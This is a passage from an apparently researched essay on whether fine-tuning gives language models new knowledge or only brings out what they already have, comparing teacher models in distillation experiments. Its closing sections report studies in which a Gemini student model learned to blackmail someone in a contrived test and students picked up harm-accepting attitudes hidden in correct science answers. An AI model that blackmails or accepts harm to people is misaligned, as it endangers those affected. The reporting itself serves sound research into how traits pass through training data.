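Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab also make an argument that does not rely on experiments. Teaching a model to write in British English amounts to teaching it to write as if it were British. It is a small step from there to teaching it to act as if it were an athlete competing for England at the World Cup, and another to teaching it to act as if England had won the 2025 World Cup. They argue that this is the same as teaching it that England won. It is hard to say at which step the model starts learning facts as well as style.

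The argument does show that the border between teaching a model how to respond and giving it knowledge is gradual. The training procedure is the same throughout, and a tone and a fact can require similar amounts of information. Identifying the winner among 32 teams takes 5 bits, the same amount the paper allows for a tone.

But small steps can add up to a large difference, and here the two ends can be separated by testing whether a prompt alone can get the output from a base model. A base model trained on British newspapers will write British English if the prompt reads like the start of a British news story. No prompt will make it reliably name the winner of a tournament played after its training data ended, unless the prompt gives the answer away. The new information enters at the step from playing for England to having won.

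The last step also has a problem. Acting as if England had won means not only naming the winner but also treating England as the defending champions next time and knowing that the other finalist lost. According to the paper's own evidence, fine-tuned models are poor at using new facts in this way. A model that can only answer "Who won?" has learned a response, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

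The results on invented facts are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Models trained on questions and answers about these facts could also supply them when filling in missing parts of articles, a format they had not practised. The models had therefore done more than memorise replies, and they could not have learned the invented facts in pre-training.

### Scores that keep rising

Another objection to the hypothesis concerns the number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took it to imply that a small number of examples should bring a model close to its best performance on a task. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 where the data allowed, in maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples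 *D* approximately as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* is a constant for a given model and task. Every tenfold increase in data therefore multiplied accuracy by the same factor. This can't continue for ever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it held over the range they tested. When they had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes, they found that errors of format levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning went on falling.

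They also tested LIMA's training data. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of the GSM8K word problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 maths examples. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to these problems in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model's in 0.24%. This is a good reason not to treat preference ratings as evidence of ability, whichever side they favour.

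Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the rising scores refute only one reading of the hypothesis. A model may already have an ability and still need many examples before it uses that ability reliably, so slow improvement doesn't show that the ability is new. This reply suits maths well because word problems require few facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) similarly warns that SFT can confound acquiring knowledge with learning the pattern of a task.

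But if this reply lets any amount of training count as bringing out what was already there, no score could refute the hypothesis. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to avoid this problem by separating training that makes the model more likely to produce behaviours it was already capable of from training that extends the set of behaviours it can reach. The paper argues that SFT can extend that set if the demonstrations are good enough. To apply this distinction to maths, one would sample many answers from the base model and check whether correct solutions were already among them.

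Raghavendra and colleagues tested new facts more directly, using 100 news events from after March 2023, when they say Llama-3 8B's training data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They supplied the news by continued pre-training, by SFT, or in the prompt, starting from either the base model or a version they had first fine-tuned on older two-step questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

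| Starting model | How it got the news | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Not at all | 8 | 12 |
| Base | Continued pre-training | 35 | 16 |
| Base | SFT | 65 | 37 |
| Base | In the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Tuned on older questions | Not at all | 32 | 27 |
| Tuned on older questions | Continued pre-training | 34 | 39 |
| Tuned on older questions | SFT | 81 | 55 |
| Tuned on older questions | In the prompt | 86 | 71 |

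The SFT data contained the direct questions, so high scores on those show only memorisation. The two-step questions are the real test because the model had not practised them. SFT on the news raised the tuned model's score on these from 27% to 55%, which is good evidence that it had stored new facts and could use some of them to answer new questions. SFT also did better than continued pre-training on the same events, consistent with the findings on questions and articles.

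The same table also shows elicitation. Tuning on older questions, with no news, raised the score on direct questions from 8% to 32%. The model may have become better at guessing famous names, or its pre-training data may have covered some of the events.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning makes a model better at absorbing and using new knowledge. For facts stored by SFT, their figures support this only weakly. On the two-step questions, fine-tuning on the news raised the base model's score by 25 points and the reasoning-tuned model's by 28, and a three-point difference on a hundred questions is not meaningful. The reasoning-tuned model scored higher mainly because it had started higher. With the news in the prompt, the gains were 22 and 44 points, so practice in reasoning seems to have helped the model use facts in its prompt much more than facts in its weights.

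### Instruction data at pre-training scale

Both sides usually assume long pre-training on documents followed by brief SFT. Two projects from 2026 instead trained models on questions and answers from the start. A network that starts from random weights has no knowledge to elicit, so any facts it later produces must have come from those examples.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, such as a request to compare one thing with another. They matched these templates to pre-training documents and had small language models fill in the blanks and compose the answers. At least 80% of each answer had to be text taken from the document. This produced about a billion pairs of instructions and answers. They then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters only on these pairs, and compared them with models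 trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

With 23 billion tokens of training data each, the model trained on instructions scored 31.7% on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic tests, and the model trained on documents scored 17.8%. With 300 billion tokens of a different corpus, the scores were 33.0% and 24.0%. Some of the gap must come from practice in answering, which the models trained on documents lacked.

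Older methods of turning documents into questions are therefore a more informative comparison. They scored 19.8% on the smaller corpus and 27.1% on the larger one. These methods usually put the questions after the document, and many of the questions make sense only alongside it, so the model learns to find answers in a text. The question-answer pairs made by Patel and colleagues stand alone, so the model has to produce the answer from its weights. That difference may explain part of the gain, although the new pairs were also more varied and had been filtered for quality.

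*It's All Training* (2026), by the company Pleias with researchers at several universities, goes further and drops separate training stages. Its dataset, SYNTH, consists of questions, reasoning and answers that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, along with other exercises such as arithmetic and editing. The developers trained a model with 600 million weights on SYNTH, with no SFT or reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, they trained two otherwise identical models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents.

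Neither of the comparison models could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the developers had fine-tuned them on about 140,000 examples. Even then, they scored 16 to 17 points below the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points below it on open-ended ones. The Wikipedia model had presumably been exposed to most of the same facts and more, since its training text must have included most of the articles behind SYNTH and it went through that text about 17 times. SYNTH's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra exercises and from the form of its text, which reworks each source passage a hundred times.

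The SYNTH models learned little about the world beyond those articles. When the developers asked their largest model about 600 Wikipedia subjects left out of the dataset, it declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the dataset. Wikipedia supported 62% of the checkable claims it did make about the omitted subjects, compared with 82% for the included ones.

These projects show that training on questions and answers can store knowledge on a large scale, but not that ordinary SFT does so, because a billion pairs is a million times as many as LIMA used. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also blurs the line between pre-training and fine-tuning by proposing to mix a small share of a field's data into pre-training rather than save it for fine-tuning. The number of examples, the number of times each fact appears and the model's prior knowledge are therefore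 better guides to what a model learned in a training stage than the stage's name.

### What both sides accept, and what divides them

The two views have more in common than their slogans suggest. Patel and colleagues accept that in the usual arrangement pre-training supplies the vast majority of a model's knowledge, and Raghavendra and colleagues that a hundred examples are enough to teach a format. On the other side, neither the researchers behind LIMA nor those who tested imitation of ChatGPT rule out that SFT can add some facts. The disagreement comes down to these questions:

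1. Does a student model take on its teacher's knowledge? If SFT passes on facts, a student should know more after learning from a well-informed teacher than from an ignorant one, given the same questions. If SFT mainly elicits what the student already has, changing the teacher should make little difference to the facts it knows.

2. What happens when the training answers contain facts that the model lacks? Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis expect harm, and Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, report that such answers drive hallucination. *MixSD* adds that using SFT to inject knowledge often damages reasoning and instruction following, but it treats this as a fault of the usual training answers, which differ too much from what the model itself would write, and proposes a remedy.

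3. How widely must a model be able to use a fact before the fact counts as knowledge? When a model can state a new fact but not reason with it, one side can call this knowledge with poor access, and the other a memorised response.

4. Are skills different from facts? An invented fact is easy to keep out of pre-training, but it is much harder to find a skill that a modern base model has never met. A model trained only on old texts offers a cleaner test, since nothing it learned in pre-training could have taught it to program a computer.

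## What changing the teacher model shows about knowledge

Suppose two teacher models answer the same medical prompts, and one has far more medical knowledge than the other. A researcher fine-tunes one copy of a student model on each set of answers, then tests both copies. If the copy trained on the more knowledgeable teacher's answers scores clearly higher, that would suggest that SFT transfers facts from teacher to student. The student, prompts and training procedure stay fixed, so this is a cleaner test than comparing a student with its own base model, as in the 2023 imitation study of ChatGPT.

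Researchers have run many experiments that swap the teacher model, mostly to find out which teacher a developer should use. The strongest teacher often does not produce the best student. Most of these experiments could hardly have detected a transfer of facts even if one had taken place, so this result is weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than it seems.

### Why equal scores are weak evidence

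A test question can show that a student took a fact from its teacher only if the base model gets the question wrong, since otherwise the student has nothing to gain. One teacher must also know the answer and the other must not, or the two sets of training answers will agree on that point. And the training prompts must bring up the fact, or the teacher's answers won't include it.

Some invented numbers show how few questions this leaves. A test has 1,000 questions. On 150 of them the base model and one teacher are wrong while the other teacher is right, which would be a large difference between teachers. The training prompts cover 10% of the facts behind those 150 questions, so only 15 questions can show an effect. Even if the student learns all 15 facts, its score will be just 1.5 points higher than the other copy's. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the standard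 error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. The largest possible effect is therefore about the size of the sampling error in one score, and the comparison involves two. Some of the error cancels because both copies answer the same questions. But if the copies disagree at random on 100 questions, which is plausible for two separate training runs, the gap between them still has a standard error of 1 point.

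More generally, the gap to expect is roughly

$$\text{gap} \approx d \times c \times r$$

where *d* is the share of test questions on which the teachers differ in this way, *c* is the share of those that the training data covers, and *r* is the share of covered facts that the student retains. The example assumed that *r* is 1, which is optimistic. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model got 72% of its disease codes right after twenty passes through the data, and two or three passes are common when students train on a teacher's answers. If the student retains half the covered facts, the gap falls to 0.75 points. Questions that only the generally weaker teacher gets right will shrink it further.

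Both views therefore predict nearly equal scores on a general test. Unequal scores are also hard to interpret, because teachers differ in more than knowledge. One may write longer answers, show more of its working, or phrase things as the student would. Any of these could raise the student's score by several points without teaching it any facts.

Facts would almost certainly pass from teacher to student if the conditions were met. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's training procedure would have been identical if a teacher that had memorised the catalogue had written their answers. A teacher that had not memorised the codes would have written wrong ones, and its student could not have learned the right ones from them. It remains uncertain how often an ordinary set of prompts and answers meets the conditions.

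### Facts from the teacher and facts from documents

The effect of changing the teacher model depends on whether the teachers take their facts from their own weights or from a document in the prompt. If a developer asks only for the dose of the invented drug morvadine, a teacher that has learned the correct dose may write 15 mg and one that hasn't may write 10 mg, so their students will train on different facts. If the developer pastes the package leaflet into the prompt, both teachers will write 15 mg, and their students should do equally well regardless of how well SFT stores facts.

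When a teacher model writes training examples from memory, changing the teacher tests only whether knowledge passes from its weights to the student. If the examples are instead based on documents in the prompt, the change tests whether it matters which model writes them. A finding that the choice of teacher made little difference is then no evidence against knowledge injection, because the documents supplied the facts. Showing whether fine-tuning stored any knowledge requires comparing the student with the same model before training.

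### Stronger teachers, weaker students

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 20 teacher models by fine-tuning five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers to a set of 100,000 instructions. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Students trained on answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B did better than those trained on answers from Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. In a comparison of seven teachers for one student, the student scored 16.15 when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's answers, 14.90 with Gemma 2 9B's, and 5.72, the lowest score, with GPT-4's.

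GPT-4 presumably knew much more than a model with nine billion weights, yet its student scored low. The experiment can't show whether that student knew more, because the score mostly measured how the answers were written. The score was the percentage of prompts on which a GPT judge preferred the student's answer to a reference model's, averaged over two tests. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's student did badly because GPT-4 writes shorter answers, which the judge preferred less often.

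They explain the other results by how compatible the teacher and student are, which they measure by the student's average loss, before training, on the teacher's answers. A lower loss means a better match. Students tended to do best with teachers from their own family, and Gemma 2 2B learned most from its own instruction-tuned version.

In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had nine teacher models solve maths problems and kept only the problems that all nine had solved, so every student trained on correct answers to the same questions. The teachers' own accuracy still did not consistently predict their students' accuracy.

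A larger experiment drew on correct answers from 30 teachers and varied which answers the student trained on. One method selected answers that should be easy for the student to learn, based on its own token probabilities and internal states. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 89.4% on the GSM8K word problems, while seven other selection methods gave scores from 19.6% to 86.9%. GSM8K tests reasoning rather than facts, but the students' scores differed by as much as 70 points even though all of them had trained on correct answers. An effect that large would obscure the point or two that a transfer of facts might add to a general test.

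Reasoning studies can even rank the same two teachers differently. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9% in code and 2.6% in maths, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 23% higher on one set of exam problems. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) took prompts from the OpenThoughts project's dataset and compared QwQ-32B with two releases of DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B produced the weakest student, and the newer, stronger release of DeepSeek-R1 produced the best. *Klear-Reasoner* calls teacher quality a bottleneck, but that conclusion seems too general, since a similar experiment had the opposite result.

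In current models, too, a stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model uses long documents in its prompt. They rewrote 3,515 public documents with new names and altered numbers, so that a teacher could not answer from memory of the originals. They kept a question only if the teacher did well with the rewritten document and badly without it. Three teachers answered the same questions. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on CL-bench, a test of 1,899 tasks that come with their own documents.

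| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 |

The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student, but that student scored only a tenth of a point below GLM-5.2's. Each student's score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the difference is too small to show which of the two was the better teacher. The three-point lead of Qwen3.8's student is probably real, and may be partly because the student and teacher belong to the same model family. Much of the lead disappeared after a round of reinforcement learning, when GLM-5.2's student scored 24.5 and Qwen3.8's scored 24.6. On a companion test with documents from everyday life, however, Qwen3.8's student stayed ahead, by 13.8 to 9.1.

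CL-bench measures reasoning over a supplied document, and Wu and colleagues designed the training data to keep out the teacher's memorized knowledge. In closed-book tests after training on Qwen3.8's answers, the student's SimpleQA score fell from 20.9 to 18.7, and its scores on three broader knowledge tests moved by a point or less. Qwen3.8 is far larger than its student and presumably knows many more facts, but the student should not be expected to learn facts about the world from documents with the names and numbers changed.

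### Changing the writer and keeping the documents

It is easier to tell whether the student learned any facts when the facts come from documents. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2025) used about 200 documents each from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. The student model wrote 30 training questions for every test question. Either the student or a larger model then wrote the answers with the source document in its prompt. After SFT on these question-answer pairs, the student took a closed-book test of 1,000 separately written questions per source. The table shows the percentage it got right.

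| Student | Who wrote the answers | Amazon | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No training | 12.6 | 46.7 | 18.6 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | The student | 69.1 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | 74.3 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No training | 16.5 | 61.9 | 31.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The student | 78.2 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.8 | 90.0 | 86.3 | 68.7 |

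The test measures factual knowledge, and SFT taught the students many facts. The 14-billion-parameter model gained between 28 and 62 points from training on answers it had written itself. Practice in the format may account for some of that gain, but elicitation can't get a model to state what an Amazon reviewer wrote if it never stored the review. Using a larger model to write the answers made almost no difference to this student, and if anything the results were slightly worse. The small effect of changing the teacher therefore doesn't show that SFT taught the model nothing.

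The 3-billion-parameter model gained 3 to 9 points from a larger teacher. Kujanpää and colleagues attribute this to the small model struggling to produce good training data, even when given the document. For the 14-billion-parameter model and Llama-3-8B, they think differences in answering style outweighed any benefit from a stronger teacher. Llama-3-8B did about as well when trained on Llama-3-70B's answers as on its own, but training on Qwen2.5-72B's answers lowered its score on the Reddit questions from 69.8% to 60.5%.

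They also tried a form of self-distillation in which the teacher cannot know anything that the student lacks, apart from the document. A frozen copy of the student serves as the teacher and has the document *c* in its prompt. The student has only the question *q* and the answer so far, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Leaving out a setting that smooths the probabilities, the loss is

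$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, q, a_{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q, a_{<i})\big)$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer, θ stands for the teacher's weights and θ′ for the student's. *D*_KL is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. At the start of training the weights are identical, so the loss comes entirely from the effect of the document on the teacher's predictions.

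With this method, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.5% on Amazon, 94.9% on Wikipedia, 92.6% on the New York Times and 77.6% on Reddit, higher than with SFT on every source. When the 72-billion-parameter model supplied both the answers and the probabilities, the scores were 81.7%, 93.6%, 90.8% and 69.9%. The teacher with more knowledge produced a worse student on all four sources, even though the students were learning facts on a large scale.

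*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar check using continued pre-training, so its results are evidence about documents and teachers more than about SFT. The source texts were 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo picked out the people, places and ideas in each text and wrote about how they were related, producing 455 million tokens. Training on this output raised Llama 3 8B's closed-book score on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts from 39.5% to 56.2%. However, Llama might have picked up some of GPT-4 Turbo's own knowledge.

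Yang therefore repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the student, as the writer. The student scored lower than it had with GPT-4 Turbo as the writer, but each doubling of the training text added about as many points as it had with GPT-4 Turbo's text. After training on 334 million tokens from the weaker writer, the student scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo's own closed-book score of about 51%. Because the writer was also a small model, the only plausible source of this greater knowledge is the texts themselves. GPT-4 Turbo's advantage as a writer could come from clearer or more accurate prose, or from what it remembered of the texts, since it already answered more questions about them than the untrained student did.

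*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) rules out that kind of memory by using invented elections, typhoons and football tournaments set in 2030 to 2035. A teacher model received the facts and wrote news articles, questions and answers about them. The student models were trained on this material with next-token prediction, SFT and a method that teaches a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the weaker OLMo-3-32B as the teacher lowered the scores of all three students by 3 to 4 points, with either 150 or 542 inserted facts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 85.5% to 82.4% with 150 facts. Any one of these drops could be chance, but scores fell in all six comparisons.

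The effect of changing the teacher depended on the type of question. With 150 facts, Llama's score barely changed on questions that asked for a single inserted fact (95.4% against 94.1%), but fell from 95% to 86% on questions about the consequences of events. The consequence questions showed the largest drop in four of the six comparisons, although Zheng and colleagues describe performance on them as fairly robust to the choice of teacher. The likely reason for the drop is that the teacher has to work out consequences from its own general knowledge. The supplied facts may state a typhoon's wind speed, for example, but not its effect on the local economy. It is harder to say whether the students learned facts or a way of reasoning from what the teacher added.

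### Medicine, telecoms and finance

Developers in specialised fields usually want a model to learn facts, reasoning and a suitable manner, and their experiments tend to mix the three. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated training questions from 26,435 medical documents and 18,665 documents in the humanities and social sciences. The student, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved on nearly every test with each of the three teachers tried, Qwen3-235B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the teachers worked from supplied documents, the experiment tests them as question writers and doesn't show whether a teacher's own medical knowledge reaches the student.

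The gains may also combine new knowledge with better handling of the test format. After training on the humanities data from Qwen3-235B, the student's score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, rose from 35.7% to 78.1%. Books on history and society can't have taught it that much about everyday life. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the student model scored 78.7%, so the base model was probably bad at the test format. On the medical side, the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 51.5% to 58.8%, and some of that may be new knowledge. But Fan and colleagues had used the MedQA test questions to guide the generation of the training data, so that score isn't an independent measure.

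In *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 67,427 telecoms examples. They claim that SFT "carries the knowledge load" and that reinforcement learning improves how the model uses that knowledge. To compare teachers, they trained students on worked answers from either a single general-purpose teacher or a mixture of teachers, then tested them on telecoms maths and on finding the cause of faults in a 5G network. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

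| Training answers | Maths, after SFT | Faults, after SFT | Maths, after reinforcement learning | Faults, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 42.2 | 35.4 | – | – |
| One general teacher | 72.0 | 59.0 | 65.2 | 72.9 |
| Mixture of teachers | 68.0 | 42.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The results after SFT favored the single teacher, which was 17 points ahead on faults, but after 100 steps of reinforcement learning the mixture was ahead on both tests. Wang and colleagues credit the variety of teachers. However, the mixture also used a different reasoning format for each type of source and automatic checks on the calculations, so the table can't show which change helped.

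Both tests mainly measure reasoning, although the fault test also depends on knowing certain diagnostic rules, such as when an antenna's tilt is too great. These rules are domain knowledge, and a strong general model that did not apply them got one of the paper's example cases wrong. But the rules in the mixture came from a system the researchers had built, and the teacher applied that system and wrote out the steps. The rules are therefore closer to a supplied document than to something the teacher knew.

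*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compares training a model for finance on another model's answers with training it on its own. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla work for CTGT, which sells models of this kind and so has an interest in the result. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on continuations written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They gave another copy hints about its own mistakes and trained it on its own corrected continuations. The second copy matched the first on a test of financial reasoning in every pair of training runs. It scored 83.6%, slightly above the 81.9% of Kimi K3, a much larger general model.

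Equal scores would normally be weak evidence, but they are more informative here because the self-distilled copy could learn only from its own abilities and whatever the hints revealed. If that was enough to match DeepSeek's student, most of the improvement in both cases probably came from eliciting abilities the models already had. The test required calculation and careful reading, so it doesn't show whether a student would learn facts about subjects such as accounting rules from a teacher that knew them better.

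Yu and colleagues also tested for censorship with 76 pairs of political questions, each matching a topic sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere. DeepSeek's answers were 45 points more censored on the Chinese topics, but its student showed no such gap. The training material was about finance, so this is another case of a teacher not passing on what the prompts did not cover.

The best evidence for using a knowledgeable teacher comes from medicine. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) chose Baichuan-M3-235B as the teacher for two small medical models. It averaged 74.8% on medical exam questions, compared with 72.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 72.6% for Fleming-R1-32B, and its lead was largest on the most specialised questions. They report that a controlled comparison of students, with the same prompts, base model and training, supported the choice.

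This project gave the student model an unusually good chance to learn facts from its teacher. The teacher answered medical questions from its own weights, and the full training set of about ten million examples must have covered much more of the field than a general dataset would. But changing the teacher could make only a small difference to exam scores. Baichuan led the other teachers by only about 2 points, so a student that absorbed everything it knew would beat students trained by the other teachers by roughly that much.

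Baichuan also scored 6 to 12 points higher on HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers to realistic health questions. Vitabile and colleagues call this advantage decisive. A student might therefore have done better by learning to reason or explain like Baichuan. Vitabile and colleagues also state that "the teacher's ceiling directly bounds the student's". That may be a sensible rule of thumb when the answers come from the teacher's weights, but Yang's experiment showed that it fails when documents supply the facts.

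### A swap that could separate the two views

A better experiment would choose the facts first, then the teachers. The researcher could take a specialised reference work, such as a catalogue of drug interactions, and ask the base model about each entry fifty times, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did. The researcher would keep only entries that the base model never gets right and that one teacher reliably gets right but the other doesn't. Suppose 1,000 remain. Both teachers would answer questions about a random 500 of them, with no documents in their prompts, and the researcher would train one copy of the student on each set of answers. The test would cover all 1,000 facts in new wording.

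If the student retains half of the facts in its teacher's answers, the copy trained by the better-informed teacher should score about 50 points higher on the 500 covered facts, with a standard error of 2 or 3 points. The other 500 facts are a control. A teacher that only has a more helpful style, or helps the student guess better, should raise scores on both halves, whereas a transfer of facts should raise them almost entirely on the covered half. Having the student rephrase both teachers' answers before training would remove most of the remaining differences in style.

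Experiments with catalogue codes and invented facts suggest that the students would differ, at least after enough passes through the data. That would show that a teacher's knowledge can reach its student, but not how much of it does in an ordinary project. A developer can estimate that more directly by checking a few hundred factual statements from the teacher's answers against a reliable source, then counting how many of the true ones the base model can't produce with any reasonable prompting. If the count is close to zero, a better-informed teacher can add almost no knowledge through the prompts that produced those answers.

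## What a student does take from its teacher

Changing the teacher has a much clearer effect on how a student behaves than on what it knows. In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two informal studies of where Gemini models get their behaviour. In the first, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team applied only the SFT stage to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the finished models on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, chances to cheat on a programming task, and 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models behaved very much like the finished ones, so later stages such as reinforcement learning seem to have added little to these traits. Every model compared had been through both pre-training and SFT, so the study can't separate the effects of those two stages. The team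 also warns that the result may not hold for other model families.

### Doubting the date

The second study, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, does isolate the SFT answers. One trait it examines is date confusion. When Gemini summarises a document dated 2026, its reasoning or answer sometimes includes doubt that the year is 2026. The team measured this with 800 such documents and used another model to count the doubtful responses.

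They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the answers. The student had date confusion when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then picked out the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date and treated them separately.

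| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | No |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini's | Yes |

The last two rows are surprising. Switching the teacher from Gemini to Olmo on 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. This is probably because deletion leaves the student with no examples of how to treat a date, so it relies on whatever it picks up from Gemini's other answers, whereas Olmo's answers give it 734 examples of treating dates differently. The team doesn't know which features of Gemini's other answers pass on the trait.

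Date confusion, in which a model's answers question whether it is 2026, looks mostly like behaviour rather than a false fact learned from the teacher. If the student had learned a wrong date as a fact, that date should have been in the training text, for instance in an answer saying that the current year is 2024. But removing every answer that the grader had marked as mentioning a date did not end the confusion, though the grader may have missed a few. No model's weights can hold today's date, because training ends before anyone uses the model. They can hold a habit for responding to dates later than any in the training text, such as accepting them or treating them as a trick, and the same base model acquired different habits from different teachers. One could check this by asking the student for the age of someone born in 1990, with no document to provoke the habit, and working out which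 year its answer assumes.

A model's behaviour can make it factually wrong even if the facts it has stored haven't changed. A lawyer whose AI assistant treated a real 2026 judgment as fictional would care little whether the cause was behaviour or knowledge.

Two other traits behaved differently. Gemini's tendency to express distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong depended on the prompts in the SFT data and hardly at all on the teacher. Its tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived test did depend on the teacher, and the prompts that mattered were 540 involving role-play. Google DeepMind suspects that the student blackmails because it learned a readiness to play roles.

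### Attitudes to harm in correct science answers

Gemini's answers may have contained mild signs of date confusion that the grader overlooked. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used training answers with no obvious connection to the behaviour they measured. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B in opposite directions on the same 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-accepting copy learned to go ahead, and the harm-avoiding copy learned to wait until the risk was gone. The attitude to harm of a third copy, trained in the same format on neutral choices such as metres or feet, did not change significantly. All three copies and the unmodified model scored between 74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test.

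These teachers then answered science and engineering questions, showing their working. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that all four had answered correctly, and trained each student on a single teacher's correct answers. None of the questions asked for anything harmful. Tang and Yen then tested the students by putting each in charge of an operation and making it choose between a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. In one scenario, the student could choose delivery routes that would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the student avoided the harm.

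| Student | Before training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

The gap between the last two columns is 15 to 28 points, on a question that the training data did not cover. Two further training runs for Qwen2.5 and Granite gave gaps of 17 to 23 points. The two attitudes made no significant difference to scores on science questions held out of training. Granite scored 64.1% with one teacher and 64.2% with the other. In the delivery scenario, both versions of Granite listed much the same benefits and risks but chose differently, as one would expect if they had the same knowledge but weighed it differently.

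The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen built the teachers from a Mistral model instead, and Granite's two results were nearly the same, at 30.3% and 30.7%. The teacher's attitude also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

Part of the signal is in a small number of ordinary words. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often words like "how" or "hold". Leaving those positions out of the loss reduced Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5 and Qwen2.5's from 27.7 to 19.6, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect. Having another model paraphrase the answers before training did not remove the gap in any of nine combinations. Rephrasing therefore can't be trusted to remove the teachers' style in the swap proposed at the end of the previous section, so the swap would have to rely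 on its control facts.

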